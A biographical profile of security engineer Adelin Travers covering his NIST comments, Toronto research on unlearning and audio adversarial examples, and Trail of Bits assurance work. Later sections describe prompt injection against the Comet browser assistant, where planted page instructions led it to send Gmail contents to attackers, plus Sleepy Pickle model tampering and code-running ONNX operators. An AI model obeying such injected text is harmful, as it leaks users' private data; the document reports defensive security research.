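# Adelin Travers: machine-learning security research and assurance work at Trail of Bits

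## Education, security jobs and standards work

Adelin Travers is a security engineer who specialises in machine learning. He looks for ways to attack systems that contain a trained model, and he examines such systems for the organisations that rely on them. According to his personal website, he is currently Principal Security Engineer at Trail of Bits, a New York security firm. He says he is interested in using "offensive, audit, and forensics methods" to develop AI that people can interpret and can use where safety is at stake. In security, offensive methods are attacks that engineers carry out to learn how a system fails.

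### Basic concepts

A machine-learning pipeline is everything that turns raw data into a decision. To build a fraud filter, for example, a bank collects records of past card payments, marks the fraudulent ones and fits a model to them, a step called training. Running the finished model on each new payment is called inference. The pipeline also includes the software that gathers and cleans the records, the training code, the servers and perhaps a rule that sends doubtful cases to a clerk. An attacker who cannot fool the model may still get in through the code around it, and much of Travers' work concerns that possibility.

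An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model get it wrong. A thief might change the size and timing of payments until a bank's fraud filter lets them through. How much the bank should worry depends on its threat model, a statement of what it is protecting, from whom, and what the attacker can do. A defence that stops a thief who can only make payments may not stop an employee who can edit the training data.

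Security firms check systems in several ways. In a penetration test, the system's owner hires people to break in and report the weaknesses they find. In an audit, which is more formal, the auditor compares a system and the way its owner runs it with a set of written requirements. Machine-learning assurance means examining a machine-learning system to give justified confidence that it is safe and secure for a stated use. The use must be stated because a filter that works well on card payments may be useless for loan applications.

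### Degrees, jobs and the Toronto doctorate

Travers holds a Diplôme d'Ingénieur, a French engineering degree, from Télécom ParisTech and a master's degree in computer science from Oxford, where the theoretical computer scientist Samson Abramsky supervised him. His site lists several jobs without dates. He worked as a security auditor for one of the Big Four accounting firms. He spent some years at a Japanese financial firm, where he briefly wrote trading algorithms and then led the creation of an in-house penetration-testing team. At Verizon Japan, he was a lead consultant on penetration tests and on governance, risk and compliance.

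Until September 2021, Travers was a second-year PhD student at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research institute, supervised by Nicolas Papernot and David Lie. Papernot's group, the CleverHans Lab, lists him among its past PhD students. The two pages that record this give no reason for his leaving.

Travers very likely did some of his security work before his doctorate. In the second half of 2022 he signed comments to a US standards body with two professional certificates, GPEN, for penetration testers, and CISM, for managers of information security. He named no employer. ISACA, which awards the CISM, normally asks candidates for several years of work in security management, more than would fit into the twelve months or so after Toronto. The undated list does not show which jobs came before the doctorate, or whether the Verizon post or another one filled the time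 between Toronto and Trail of Bits.

### The AI Village's advice to NIST

Travers' work on standards began while he was still a student. In July 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public for help with its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that want to find and reduce the risks of the AI systems they build or use. AI Village's *Comment on FR Doc # 2021-16176* (2021) arrived on 18 August, the day before the deadline.

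The AI Village is a community of hackers and data scientists who teach the public about the use and abuse of AI in security and privacy. Sven Cattell, a data scientist with a doctorate in mathematics, founded it in 2018. It runs talks, demonstrations and contests at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas.

Nine people wrote the response, with Travers as first author. Anita Nikolich and Anusha Ghosh were at the University of Illinois, Brian Pendleton was at Marymount University, and Abhishek Gupta had founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Stella Biderman was at the research group EleutherAI, Erick Galinkin at the security company Rapid7, and Brian Martin at the drug maker AbbVie. John Irwin was on Nvidia's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to test them.

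One of the main complaints Travers, Nikolich and colleagues made in *AI Village (AIV) Response to the NIST RFI on Artificial Intelligence Risk* was that academic papers often highlight dangers that do not yet arise in real deployments. They asked NIST to separate the risks that somebody could bring about in current systems from those that depend on unrealistic assumptions, and to estimate how likely those assumptions are to come true. In effect, they were asking for a threat model behind every risk. Travers, the first author, was writing academic papers on attacks at the time.

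They also wanted NIST to define risk for both the model and the whole system, because interactions between components can make a danger larger or smaller. For the same reason, they asked that organisations keep track of the inputs a model expects and every output it might produce. Programmers whose code receives a model's answers need to know what those answers could be, because the code may fail on one they didn't plan for, and some such bugs are security holes.

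In the response, Travers and colleagues wrote that two standard references for security testing, one of them NIST's own, did not apply to AI systems, partly because machine-learning models are probabilistic. Tools for planning an assessment or setting its scope were also scarce, and where no outside assessor existed, vendors judged their own products. They cited the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a lesson for anyone designing outside assessment, a warning that applies to assessors as well as vendors. Travers later joined a firm that sells assessments of this kind, so he was arguing for what became his own line of work, though the concern about vendors judging their own products still holds.

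Their boldest request was that agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission fine organisations that do not comply, because "a framework must be enforceable to have impact." Their model was the European data-protection law, whose fines can reach 4% of a company's turnover.

The nine also wanted guidance specific enough for a bank, a drug company or a factory control system, and requirements that a small firm could meet in stages. Yet they called NIST's aim of adapting the framework to every kind of organisation a double-edged sword, since a text that general may be too vague to follow. They proposed a general framework with guidance for particular industries built on it. They asked for a checklist of common biases, security flaws and risks, like the OWASP Top 10, a well-known list of the most common weaknesses in web applications. For the framework as a whole, they suggested a pairing that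 security staff already knew: NIST's Cybersecurity Framework for policy, and the CIS Controls, a list of concrete protective measures, for daily operation. They thought security deserved more weight than NIST's other goals because all the others depend on it.

Companies often do not know whether the security team, the data scientists or the compliance office should be responsible for AI risk, so the response recommended that NIST set out who belongs in an AI team and what each member does. It advised against creating a new department for AI risk, which would need its own budget and become another department working in isolation. It also recommended that NIST consider how to remove people's data when they withdraw consent, a problem Travers worked on in Toronto.

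NIST published a concept paper on 14 December 2021 and invited comments until 25 January 2022 (NIST, 2021). The AI Village responded again, this time with Travers as the only author. His site lists the response but does not summarise it.

### Travers' own comments on the second draft

Travers sent NIST nineteen pages of comments under his own name after it issued the second draft of its AI Risk Management Framework on 18 August 2022, and they give a fuller view of his thinking. NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* shows that the AI Village commented separately on the same draft, so these opinions are his and not the group's.

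In *Comments on the 2nd draft of the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, Travers welcomed the draft's attention to whole systems and called the core of the framework an excellent starting point. His main objection was that the draft gave too much space to managing bias, which he considered essential, and too little to security. The security passages dealt mostly with data and models, and he wanted NIST to look at the underlying hardware and software as well. One of his examples was the "sponge example", an input that an attacker designs to make a model use as much energy or time as possible. The model's answers may still be correct, but the service slows down or stops. He also made an argument that security specialists make less often, that attacking a system in a controlled way is a way to learn how it works.

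The draft referred to "ongoing audits" of deployed systems, but Travers preferred "testing", because an audit implies a formal and systematic method that organisations did not yet commonly have for AI. He also identified a research gap, the lack of good methods for estimating how much work a technical audit of an AI system would take and for deciding what it should cover. He recommended threat modelling, which security teams already practised, for mapping risks in advance.

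His most persistent worry was that organisations would just tick boxes. NIST had published a playbook alongside the draft, with suggested actions and, under a separate heading on transparency, questions for organisations to document. Travers noted more than twenty times that one of these questions should probably be a required action. One such question was whether independent third parties can audit the system. If a company only has to document the answer, it can write that no outsider can audit its system and change nothing.

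Travers replied that a system's intended use should decide which of the draft's characteristics of trustworthy AI it needs, and how much of each. *The AI RMF Does not Address Common Needs*, a post on the AI Village's blog that gives only its writer's own views, argues that training a model to resist adversarial examples lowers its accuracy and, in malware detection, can even shorten the time attackers need to find a way round it. The post argues that frequent retraining and a quick response would protect such models better. This is a fair objection to one kind of security measure, but not to Travers' request for attention to the hardware and software. Both writers wanted NIST to be frank about trade-offs.

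### What NIST adopted by 2023 and since

NIST released the finished *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* on 26 January 2023. It divides an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Roughly, an organisation sets rules and responsibilities, works out where its AI systems could do harm, assesses those risks and then acts on them.

The request for enforcement failed, and the framework is voluntary, as NIST had intended from the outset. The outcome was much closer to what the AI Village had asked for on systems, since the 2023 text describes risk as arising from how technical parts combine with a system's use, its operators and other AI systems around it. The framework lists "secure and resilient" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI rather than making security the foundation.

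Guidance for specific industries came late and piecemeal. NIST designed its framework to apply to any sector and has since added "profiles" that apply it to narrower fields. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a profile for generative AI from July 2024 and a concept note from April 2026 for one on critical infrastructure. The critical infrastructure profile, once it exists, would be the nearest thing to the industry layer that Travers and colleagues described in 2021.

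Most of the security detail has gone into other documents. NIST has drafted a Cyber AI Profile, which builds on both the Cybersecurity Framework and the AI framework, according to the National Law Review. It is also preparing "overlays" that adapt its existing security controls to AI systems. The AI Village suggested a similar pairing, with policy guidance in one document and concrete controls in another. In November 2026, NIST (2026) also released a new draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, focused on agentic systems, which carry out tasks by themselves. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December.

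The framework is under revision. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These changes don't address Travers' 2022 criticism, which was that bias crowded out security, not that bias should be removed. NIST has also renamed its whole AI programme. Its topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), has had that title since at least September 2026, though the framework keeps its old name.

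A later text that matches a request is weak evidence that the request influenced it. More than seventy organisations and individuals, including Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, commented on the second draft alone, and many security specialists would have asked for similar things.

### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the ways attackers target AI systems. A short 2024 biography of Travers, in Brown, Travers and Khlaaf's *Trail of Bits's Response to PEO IEW&S Automated AIBOM RFI*, credits him with contributions to both ATLAS and the NIST framework. His submissions confirm the NIST contributions. The biography is the only evidence for his ATLAS work, and it does not describe what he contributed or when. The standards work he lists on his own site is all for NIST.

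## Research at the University of Toronto

Travers co-wrote four papers in Toronto, all with Papernot. One, on removing people's data from trained models, appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2021. Travers lists the other three as preprints, which researchers post online themselves.

### Removing a person's data from a model

Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR let people ask a company to erase their data. Deleting a record from a database is simple, but a model trained on the record may have memorised part of it, and an attacker may be able to extract that part.

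Training proceeds in many small steps. At each step, the software measures the model's errors on a small random batch of records and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. Each step starts from the result of the one before, so one record affects all the later steps, and nobody has an efficient way to calculate its share of the final parameters and subtract it. The obvious remedy is to delete the record and train again from scratch, which is slow and expensive for a large model.

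*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2019) proposed a way to get the same guarantee with less computation. Six students share first authorship, in alphabetical order: Lucas Bourtoule, Varun Chandrasekaran, Christopher Choquette-Choo, Hengrui Jia, Travers and Baiwu Zhang. The other two authors are David Lie and Nicolas Papernot.

Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. "Machine Unlearning" therefore requires that, after a record is unlearned, each possible model be exactly as likely as if the record had never been in the data. Differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one record can affect a model, does not meet this standard because the limit must be above zero for the model to learn anything.

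Their method is called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. Suppose a bank wants to train a fraud filter on a million past payments. It first divides them at random into ten shards of 100,000. It then trains a separate model on each shard and passes no information between the models, so each payment influences only one model.

The bank divides each shard into five slices of 20,000 payments. It trains the shard's model on the first slice and saves a copy, continues training on the first two slices together and saves another copy, and so on until the model has trained on all five. When a new payment arrives, all ten models classify it and the bank uses the majority result.

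Now a customer asks the bank to erase a payment that is in the fourth slice of the seventh shard. The bank deletes it, goes back to the copy of the seventh model that it saved after the third slice, and repeats the last two steps. It leaves the other nine models alone.

### What one deletion costs

If training time grows in proportion to the number of examples, as Bourtoule and colleagues confirmed in a controlled test, and every slicing step makes the same number of passes over its data, then the steps for five slices take 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of time, or 15 in all. To delete a payment in the first slice, the bank must repeat all 15 units. Deleting one in the second slice takes 14 units, and the later slices take 12, 9 and 5. The average is 11 units, or about 73% of the training time for that shard. Since only one shard in ten needs retraining, the deletion takes about 7.3% as long as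 full retraining.

For S equal shards and R slices, step i costs i units, and the bank must repeat it whenever the record is in slice i or an earlier one, which has probability i/R. The expected work is the sum of i²/R over all the steps, or (R+1)(2R+1)/6. Training the whole shard costs R(R+1)/2. Dividing the first by the second, and then by the number of shards, gives

expected cost = (1/S) × (2R+1)/(3R)

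as a fraction of full retraining, where full retraining means the same total amount of training on undivided data.

Most of the saving comes from sharding. Slicing saves at most a third of the work on average, however many slices the bank makes, but it requires little beyond disk space for the saved copies. Sharding has a bigger drawback, because each model learns from less data and may be less accurate.

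Bourtoule and colleagues tested the method with 20 shards, each divided into 50 slices, and handled the requests for each dataset as one batch. They counted the examples that needed retraining rather than measuring elapsed time.

| Dataset | Deletion requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 times | under 2 |
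| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 times | under 2 |
| Mini-ImageNet (photographs, 100 categories) | 4 | 8.01 times | 16.7 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 categories) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 |

The ImageNet loss is in top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct category is among the model's five best guesses.

These speed-ups are far below the twentyfold or more that a single deletion would give, because requests handled together usually fall in different shards. Eight random requests affect about seven of the 20 shards on average, and 39 requests affect about 17. Once there are about three times as many requests as shards, SISA is no faster than retraining everything. Bourtoule and colleagues replied that real requests are rare, citing Google's right-to-be-forgotten figures, which suggest about one request per million records.

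The accuracy loss on photographs is a more serious problem. Averaging the models' confidence scores, instead of counting votes, reduced the average ImageNet loss from about 16 points to 12. Starting from a model already trained on public data helped much more. With ten shards and a simpler set of photographs, the top-5 loss fell below one point. Starting from such a model only works if nobody asks to remove anything from the public data.

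A company that can predict who will ask for deletion can also group those people's records in a few small shards. In a simulation with three countries, this reduced retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. The authors warned that people whom a model treats unfairly may be the most likely to leave, so grouping their records could make its predictions less fair.

### Why the model alone cannot prove deletion

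SISA only helps if the company runs it. Bourtoule and colleagues assumed an honest company, and suggested that it could publish its code or let a regulator review it. Two of them, Jia and Papernot, then studied dishonest companies with Anvith Thudi and Ilia Shumailov. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi et al., 2021) showed that a company could claim to have unlearned a record without changing its model. The paper appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2022, and Travers was not an author.

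The trick depends on the way training averages over batches. Suppose the company logs the batch used at each step and the resulting parameters. An auditor can repeat any step and check that the parameters match, allowing for tiny rounding differences between computers. To cheat, the company takes each batch that contained the deleted record, finds another without it that would have changed the parameters in almost the same way, and substitutes that batch in the log. The model is unchanged, but the log passes the check and no longer contains the record. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

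They tried it on only one small model, which recognizes handwritten digits, by drawing random batches and keeping the closest match. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged and real parameters were about 0.000001 apart. The error stayed below 0.0001 even when they drew replacements from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. They proved that forging gets easier as batches grow. They accepted that a better check might catch their forgeries, but they expected forgers to improve as well.

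Someone can still be harmed even if the same model could have come from data without the record. The company found the alternative batches only because it already had the parameters to aim for, which it got by training on the record. Honest training without the record would probably have led to a different model. Nobody can tell from a single finished model whether it was trained on the record.

Thudi and colleagues concluded that a company can prove unlearning only by letting outsiders check the procedure it ran. Their result most undermines approximate unlearning, in which a company adjusts a model's parameters directly to resemble those of a retrained model. That resemblance isn't evidence of unlearning if the original model already resembles a retrained one. Retraining methods such as SISA are still well defined, but someone has to verify that the retraining took place. Cryptographic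 proof that a computer ran a calculation would not be enough, because the company could run it on the forged batches. An auditor would also need to control where the data came from.

Researchers are still looking for a test that outsiders can use. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) describes definitions based on retraining as "generally not auditable" and proposes a statistical test of the model's outputs instead. This test is easier to carry out, but it checks how the model behaves, not how the company made it. Research on the subject continued in July 2026 with *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026). Researchers also still build on SISA. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts it to remove an entire category from an image classifier.

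Unlearning is harder for language models. SISA loses the most accuracy on complex tasks, and a developer using it on a language model would have to train and run many weaker models instead of one. Up to 2025, most research on unlearning in language models used approximate methods, which change a finished model so that it stops producing the unwanted material. A developer can show that the model's answers have changed but, according to Thudi and colleagues' argument, cannot prove from its parameters that the data's influence is gone.

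### Fooling voice authentication

Some banks identify customers by their voices, and an attacker can alter a recording so that the software mistakes the speaker. In *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021), Travers and colleagues argued against judging such adversarial examples by whether people can hear the alteration, as researchers had mostly done. Travers is the sole first author, followed by Lorna Licollari, Guanghan Wang, Chandrasekaran, Adam Dziedzic, Lie and Papernot.

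Their first objection was that nobody can verify that an alteration is inaudible. Whether someone hears it depends on their ears and training, the headphones, the volume and the background noise. The authors noticed that even their own concentration affected what they heard. An attacker also doesn't need the alteration to be inaudible. A bank employee who checks a recording doesn't have the original to compare it with, so the recording only has to sound plausible, like a customer on a bad line.

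An attack that people can't hear can still fail, because a bank can examine the recording with software at each stage of its pipeline. One earlier attack hid its changes between 7 and 8 kHz, where human hearing is less sensitive. Ordinary telephone equipment removes most sound in that band anyway, so a bank can filter it out. The researchers adapted this attack to speaker identification, where it reduced the system's accuracy to 31.3%. A filter at 7 kHz brought accuracy back to 79.3%, and a slightly stricter one brought it to 92%. Another check, a single line of code, caught every attack that tampered directly with the spectrogram, a chart of a sound's frequencies over time. An attacker who knows about that check can evade it, but only with larger changes and more computing.

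The paper therefore sorts attacks by what they evade. An overt attack isn't designed to evade a human listener. A covert one evades the listener but not the software checks, and a surreptitious one evades both. The authors built a surreptitious attack designed to fool the model while keeping the spectrogram close to the original. Compared with a standard attack that reduced accuracy by the same amount, it changed the spectrogram half as much and the sound itself about 1.25 times as much.

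To find out whether people would notice, they recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker heard six labelled examples as training and then rated 30 recordings as normal, abnormal or unsure. The recordings included three pure tones to catch anyone answering at random. They kept 119 of the 150 submissions.

Workers rated recordings from an earlier attack, which hides commands in songs, as abnormal 93.7% of the time. At low distortion, they rated the new attack normal almost as often as clean, genuine speech, within 4.75 percentage points. The standard attack did about as well, so the new attack's advantage is in the software checks, not in how it sounds. At a hundred times that distortion, workers rated the new attack abnormal 61.77% of the time.

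The listeners also rejected 46.22% of the genuine but noisy recordings, so a bank that relied on people like them would turn away many real customers. Both attacks scored better than randomly chosen genuine speech, but the comparison was biased in their favor because the authors had picked fairly clean recordings to alter. The listeners were trained on six examples, much less training than a bank's fraud investigator would have.

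These results depend on the attacker knowing the whole pipeline. To test an attack without that knowledge, the researchers designed it on a substitute system and then tried it on the real one. It could still reduce accuracy from 93% to zero, but with changes to the sound ten to a hundred times larger. Trying to protect the spectrogram as well made the disturbance worse, because the substitute's internal steps did not match those of the real system. The researchers concluded that earlier work had overstated the threat by ignoring the rest of the pipeline. The AI Village made a similar complaint to NIST in 2021.

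That conclusion holds for altered recordings, but attackers have since gained an easier way to defeat voice authentication, which is to clone a voice with AI. In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds Bank account with an AI-generated copy of his voice. In July 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference that AI had defeated voiceprints, which some financial institutions still accepted. Voice cloning is consistent with the paper's argument that an attack only has to sound plausible.

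### A stress test for trading systems

One of the Toronto papers applies the same whole-system view to finance, a field Travers knew from writing trading algorithms in Japan. In *Interpretability in Safety-Critical Financial Trading Systems* (2021), Gabriel Deza, Travers, the economist Colin Rowat and Papernot looked for small changes in market data that would make an automated trader lose money.

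They built a trading system that scores the mood of Twitter posts about a company, uses the scores to forecast how its share price will move that day, and buys in the morning if the forecast is high enough. It always sells by the close. They picked eight companies at random from the S&P 500: Hasbro, Autodesk, Xilinx, Cardinal Health, BorgWarner, Charter Communications, Celanese and Diamondback Energy.

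For the stress test, they calculated which input most affected the forecast and changed it slightly to raise or lower the forecast, or to make it more or less certain. They repeated this many times, keeping each input within its historical range. Each altered input therefore looked ordinary on its own, though the combination might never occur in a real market.

Raising the forecasts for Charter made the system trade on 74.7% of days instead of 40%, and the average return per trade fell from 0.32% to 0.17%. In the paper's main example, the total return fell from 21.3% to 7.7%, or to about a third of its original value, though the introduction describes this as a fall "by almost 1/3".

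Bad forecasts did not always lose money. Making the Autodesk forecasts more certain increased the forecasting errors, but one strategy's return rose from 2.2% to 10.3%. A wrong forecast can keep the system out of a losing trade, or may not change its decision. Testing only the forecasting model would not show how its errors affect trading returns.

The trading system was not very good. One Charter strategy returned more than 12,000% on its training data but 12.2% on new data, which suggests that the model had largely memorised the past. The stress test is useful as a method, but these returns are little evidence of how a professional trading system would cope.

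### Machine-learning governance

In the broadest of the four papers, a survey titled *SoK: Machine Learning Governance*, Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021) argued that society can balance the benefits and risks of machine learning only if model owners, users and regulators have reliable ways to deal with one another. Chandrasekaran, Jia, Thudi, Travers and Mohammad Yaghini share first authorship, and Papernot is the sixth author. The researchers wanted proof of who owns a model, ways to hold people responsible for its failures, evidence that it meets its requirements, and means to correct or retire it. They also argued that this evidence should come from the training process as well as from inspecting the finished model. For example, an auditor inside the company can read SISA's deletion code, while an outsider who can only query the model gets many false alarms. The paper assumes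 that the underlying computer systems are secure, which Travers' later work does not.

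## Assurance work at Trail of Bits

By February 2024 Travers was a Senior Machine Learning Assurance Engineer at Trail of Bits, according to biographies attached to a submission by Brown and colleagues to the US Army. The engineering director for machine-learning assurance was Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of critical software, according to the same biographies and a Trail of Bits presentation to IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Travers' site now lists him as Principal Security Engineer, which is probably a promotion.

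No source gives the date Travers joined Trail of Bits or calls him the lead of the practice. He uses the word "lead" on his site, but for his consulting job at Verizon Japan. Khlaaf moved to the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, in 2024, and no public evidence shows that Travers took over. His site is undated, so it does not show whether he still held the principal's post in 2026.

### Khlaaf's case for a defined operating context

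The practice was new, or nearly new, when Travers joined it. The firm, which then had just over a hundred employees, announced it on 14 March 2023. Trail of Bits' *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023) promised benchmarks for the cybersecurity skills of future models and a way of assessing AI systems that would draw on both safety and security engineering.

Khlaaf (2023) had set out the reasoning behind it a week earlier in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, arguing that AI developers had borrowed terms from safety engineering without keeping their meanings. To a safety engineer, a safe system does not harm people, property or the environment, even when it works as its makers intended. Many AI researchers use "safety" to mean alignment, getting a system to pursue human goals and values. Khlaaf classes alignment as a system requirement, a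 statement of what somebody wants the system to do. A self-driving car can meet the requirement to drive its passenger somewhere and still hit another car, so it needs a separate safety requirement to prevent collisions.

Khlaaf argues that good intentions do not remove the need to search for hazards, because a complex system can cause harm that nobody foresaw when they wrote down its goals. This is a convincing reply to an alignment researcher who might say that a properly aligned car would avoid collisions because people want to avoid them too. But it doesn't depend on Khlaaf's stronger claim that alignment should not count as part of safety at all.

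Khlaaf also objected to methods that AI developers had taken from hardware. Electrical parts break at random, at rates that engineers can measure and use to calculate how often a machine will fail. Software does not wear out. A mistake in its design causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it recur, and fixing it means changing the design. A failure rate does little to help an assessor find the mistake.

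Security methods such as threat modelling deal with attackers, while a safety assessment looks at what the system might do to the people around it. A threat model of a bank's fraud filter would cover a thief who disguises stolen-card payments, but it could easily miss the filter blocking honest customers' cards, because no attacker is involved. Travers had recommended threat modelling to NIST in 2022 as a way to map AI risks in general, but Khlaaf gave it a narrower role.

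Khlaaf's remedy uses the operational design domain, a concept from self-driving cars that describes the conditions in which a system is supposed to work properly. For a car, these might be motorways in dry weather. The assessor looks for hazards within those conditions, rates each one by how likely and how severe the harm would be, and asks what could take the system outside them. A general-purpose model has no such boundary, and Khlaaf considered its risks impossible to assess as a whole because it has too many possible uses.

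That is awkward for companies that sell general-purpose models, since the lack of a fixed use is the selling point. The method suits a company that builds one product on such a model and can say what the product is for. It is much less useful for deciding whether the developer should have released the model.

### Threat models for whole systems

Trail of Bits offers both threat modelling and operational design domains, according to *AI/ML Security and Safety*, the firm's description of its services in 2026. The services cover training data, model files, hardware and AI agents.

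In his talk *Holistic ML Threat Models*, Travers (2024) criticised a common shortcut, in which a security team adds a list of attacks on the machine-learning model to its usual software threat model. The team then considers the model separately from the surrounding software and the system's safety and privacy requirements, and so misses serious risks. He proposed examining all of them together, at every stage from data collection to daily use. Trail of Bits lists three venues for the talk: the AI Village's programme at BSidesSF, a security conference in San Francisco; Graph the Planet; and a Tokyo AI event, for which the slides are in Japanese.

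He had taken the same position with the AI Village in 2021 and in the Toronto paper on voice authentication.

Trail of Bits calls its threat-modelling process TRAIL, short for Threat and Risk Analysis Informed Lifecycle. Kelly Kaoudis, an engineer at the firm, explained in *Threat modeling the TRAIL of Bits way* (2025) that the team first lists a system's components and groups them into zones by how far each can be trusted. It then traces the connections between zones, works out who might attack and writes a scenario for each plausible attack. The connections between zones matter most because they are where untrusted people's data reaches a component that may act on it.

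The testers use the scenarios to decide where to look. For each weakness they find, they rate its severity and how hard it is to exploit, and describe to the client how an attack would go. Trail of Bits also supplies automated checks that the client can run on later versions of its code, as well as working demonstrations, and tests again once the client has made repairs.

### The review of the Comet browser

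Perplexity, an AI search company, hired Trail of Bits before launching Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI assistant. The assistant can read pages and act for the user, including in accounts where the user is already logged in. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes how the testers used a TRAIL threat model to choose their attacks and found four techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail.

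All four were forms of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will read. The model receives the user's request and the text of a web page in one stream, and cannot reliably distinguish between them. The testers wrote pages containing fake security checks, system instructions and user requests. A user might ask for a summary of such a page, and the assistant would follow the page's instructions, open the user's email and send the contents to the attacker.

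Comet illustrates what Travers meant in the talk. A page that can only change the wording of a summary is a nuisance, but this attack was serious because the same assistant could read email and send data out. A list of attacks on the model alone would not have shown that. The review also exposes a difficulty for Khlaaf's method, because a browser's operating conditions include any page on the web.

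Trail of Bits traced the weaknesses to a failure to treat outside content as untrusted, and made five recommendations for other developers based on its findings. Perplexity has published its own account of the repairs. The review is the firm's work, and there is no reason to credit it to Travers, because Trail of Bits lists only two blog posts under his name, both from 2024 and on other subjects.

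Outsiders have few full reports to judge the practice by. In 2026 the firm listed only two public assessments of AI systems, although its sales page says "We publish everything". Both were from 2023, and together they took six person-weeks. The longer one covered YOLOv7, a widely used program for recognising objects in images, in which the firm found 11 vulnerabilities. Most clients presumably want their weaknesses kept private, which is reasonable, but it means the firm chooses which results the public sees.

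A review by Trail of Bits does not guarantee that a system is secure. Harrison (2026), in *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal*, reports that attackers took $129 million from Balancer and $8 million from Bunni in 2025, after the firm had audited both cryptocurrency projects. Neither was an AI system, and the code may have changed after the audits, but the same limit applies to any assessment of this kind.

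### Why loading a model can mean running a program

Many trained models come in files that contain more than data, though people often download them as they would a photograph, assuming they contain nothing else. Python, the language of most machine-learning work, has a built-in format called pickle for saving objects to disk. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. Opening the file runs them, so whoever wrote it can run code on the computer of anyone who opens it. Python's documentation warns against opening pickle files from untrusted sources.

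Code hidden in a pickle file can take over the computer that loads it. Boyan Milanov of Trail of Bits described a subtler attack, which he named Sleepy Pickle, in *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024). The hidden code alters the model while the computer is loading it. The parameters stored in the file don't change, so comparing them with the original reveals nothing wrong. Milanov used the attack to make one model recommend bleach as a cure for flu, another steal users' data and a third put links to a fraudulent site in its summaries. A variant, Sticky Pickle, copies itself into new files when the victim saves the altered model. These were demonstrations, and each attack requires the victim to load a file that the attacker has tampered with.

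Trail of Bits built Fickling, a free tool for detecting hostile code in such files. A more thorough solution is a file format that contains no instructions to run. One such format, Safetensors, from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, stores the parameters and a short description of them. Trail of Bits reviewed Safetensors in March 2023 for Hugging Face and two other AI organisations, and found no serious flaw that would let an attacker run code.

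Travers' own finding concerns ONNX, a format that many developers consider safer than pickle. ONNX is a standard for moving models between machine-learning frameworks, and ONNX Runtime is a program that runs them. An ONNX model is a chain of operators, or computing steps, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. A developer who needs a step that the standard lacks can write a custom operator, which is ordinary code that runs with the same permissions as the program using the model.

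Travers wrote a custom operator that also created files on the computer, a task unrelated to calculating a prediction. Even creating a harmless file shows the risk, because code that can write a file can usually do much else. OffSecML, an online collection of attacks on machine-learning systems, credits the idea to "alkaet", the username in his website's address.

The attack is harder to carry out than one using pickle. The custom operator's code is in a separate library that the victim must install along with the model, so OffSecML rates the attack as difficult to use remotely. The makers of ONNX Runtime could not simply fix this as a bug, because custom operators are meant to run a developer's code. The finding matters most to a company that accepts a model together with its supporting software and inspects only the model.

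He may have done this work before he joined the firm. OffSecML's entry existed by 8 January 2024, and a month later Brown and colleagues listed the work among his past research, along with the Toronto papers and some work on "fingerprinting ML services", which means identifying a model from how an online service behaves.

### How safe shared models are

Kellas, Christou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. They built a loader that analyzes a machine-learning library's source code, works out what its models legitimately need to do, and blocks everything else. It stopped every malicious model in their collection but loaded only 79.8% of the harmless ones. Developers whose harmless models won't load will be tempted to switch the protection off.

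Liu, Meng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, identified 22 ways in which five major frameworks load pickle data. Existing scanners, which search a file for known signs of hostile code, missed 19 of them. The researchers also found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse, and even the best scanner missed 89% of these. In September 2025 Trail of Bits gave Fickling a stricter method, which accepts only operations known to be harmless and treats the rest as suspect.

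Avoiding pickle helps, but it doesn't guarantee that a model is safe to load. *When Secure Isn't* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro, Zanero and colleagues, 2025) examines frameworks that advertise secure model loading and reports six previously unknown flaws that let an attacker run code. It concludes that no file format can guarantee safety by itself, because the software that reads the file may have its own weaknesses. Travers' custom operator also supports this conclusion.

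### The A2AS framework

Travers is one of 18 people who wrote *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025). *A2AS* proposes a standard security layer to protect AI agents from prompt injection, comparable to the one HTTPS provides for websites. The layer would limit what an agent may do, verify where its instructions come from and mark outside content as untrusted. The paper lists Travers under "Other", without an employer, so it is not evidence of a Trail of Bits position.

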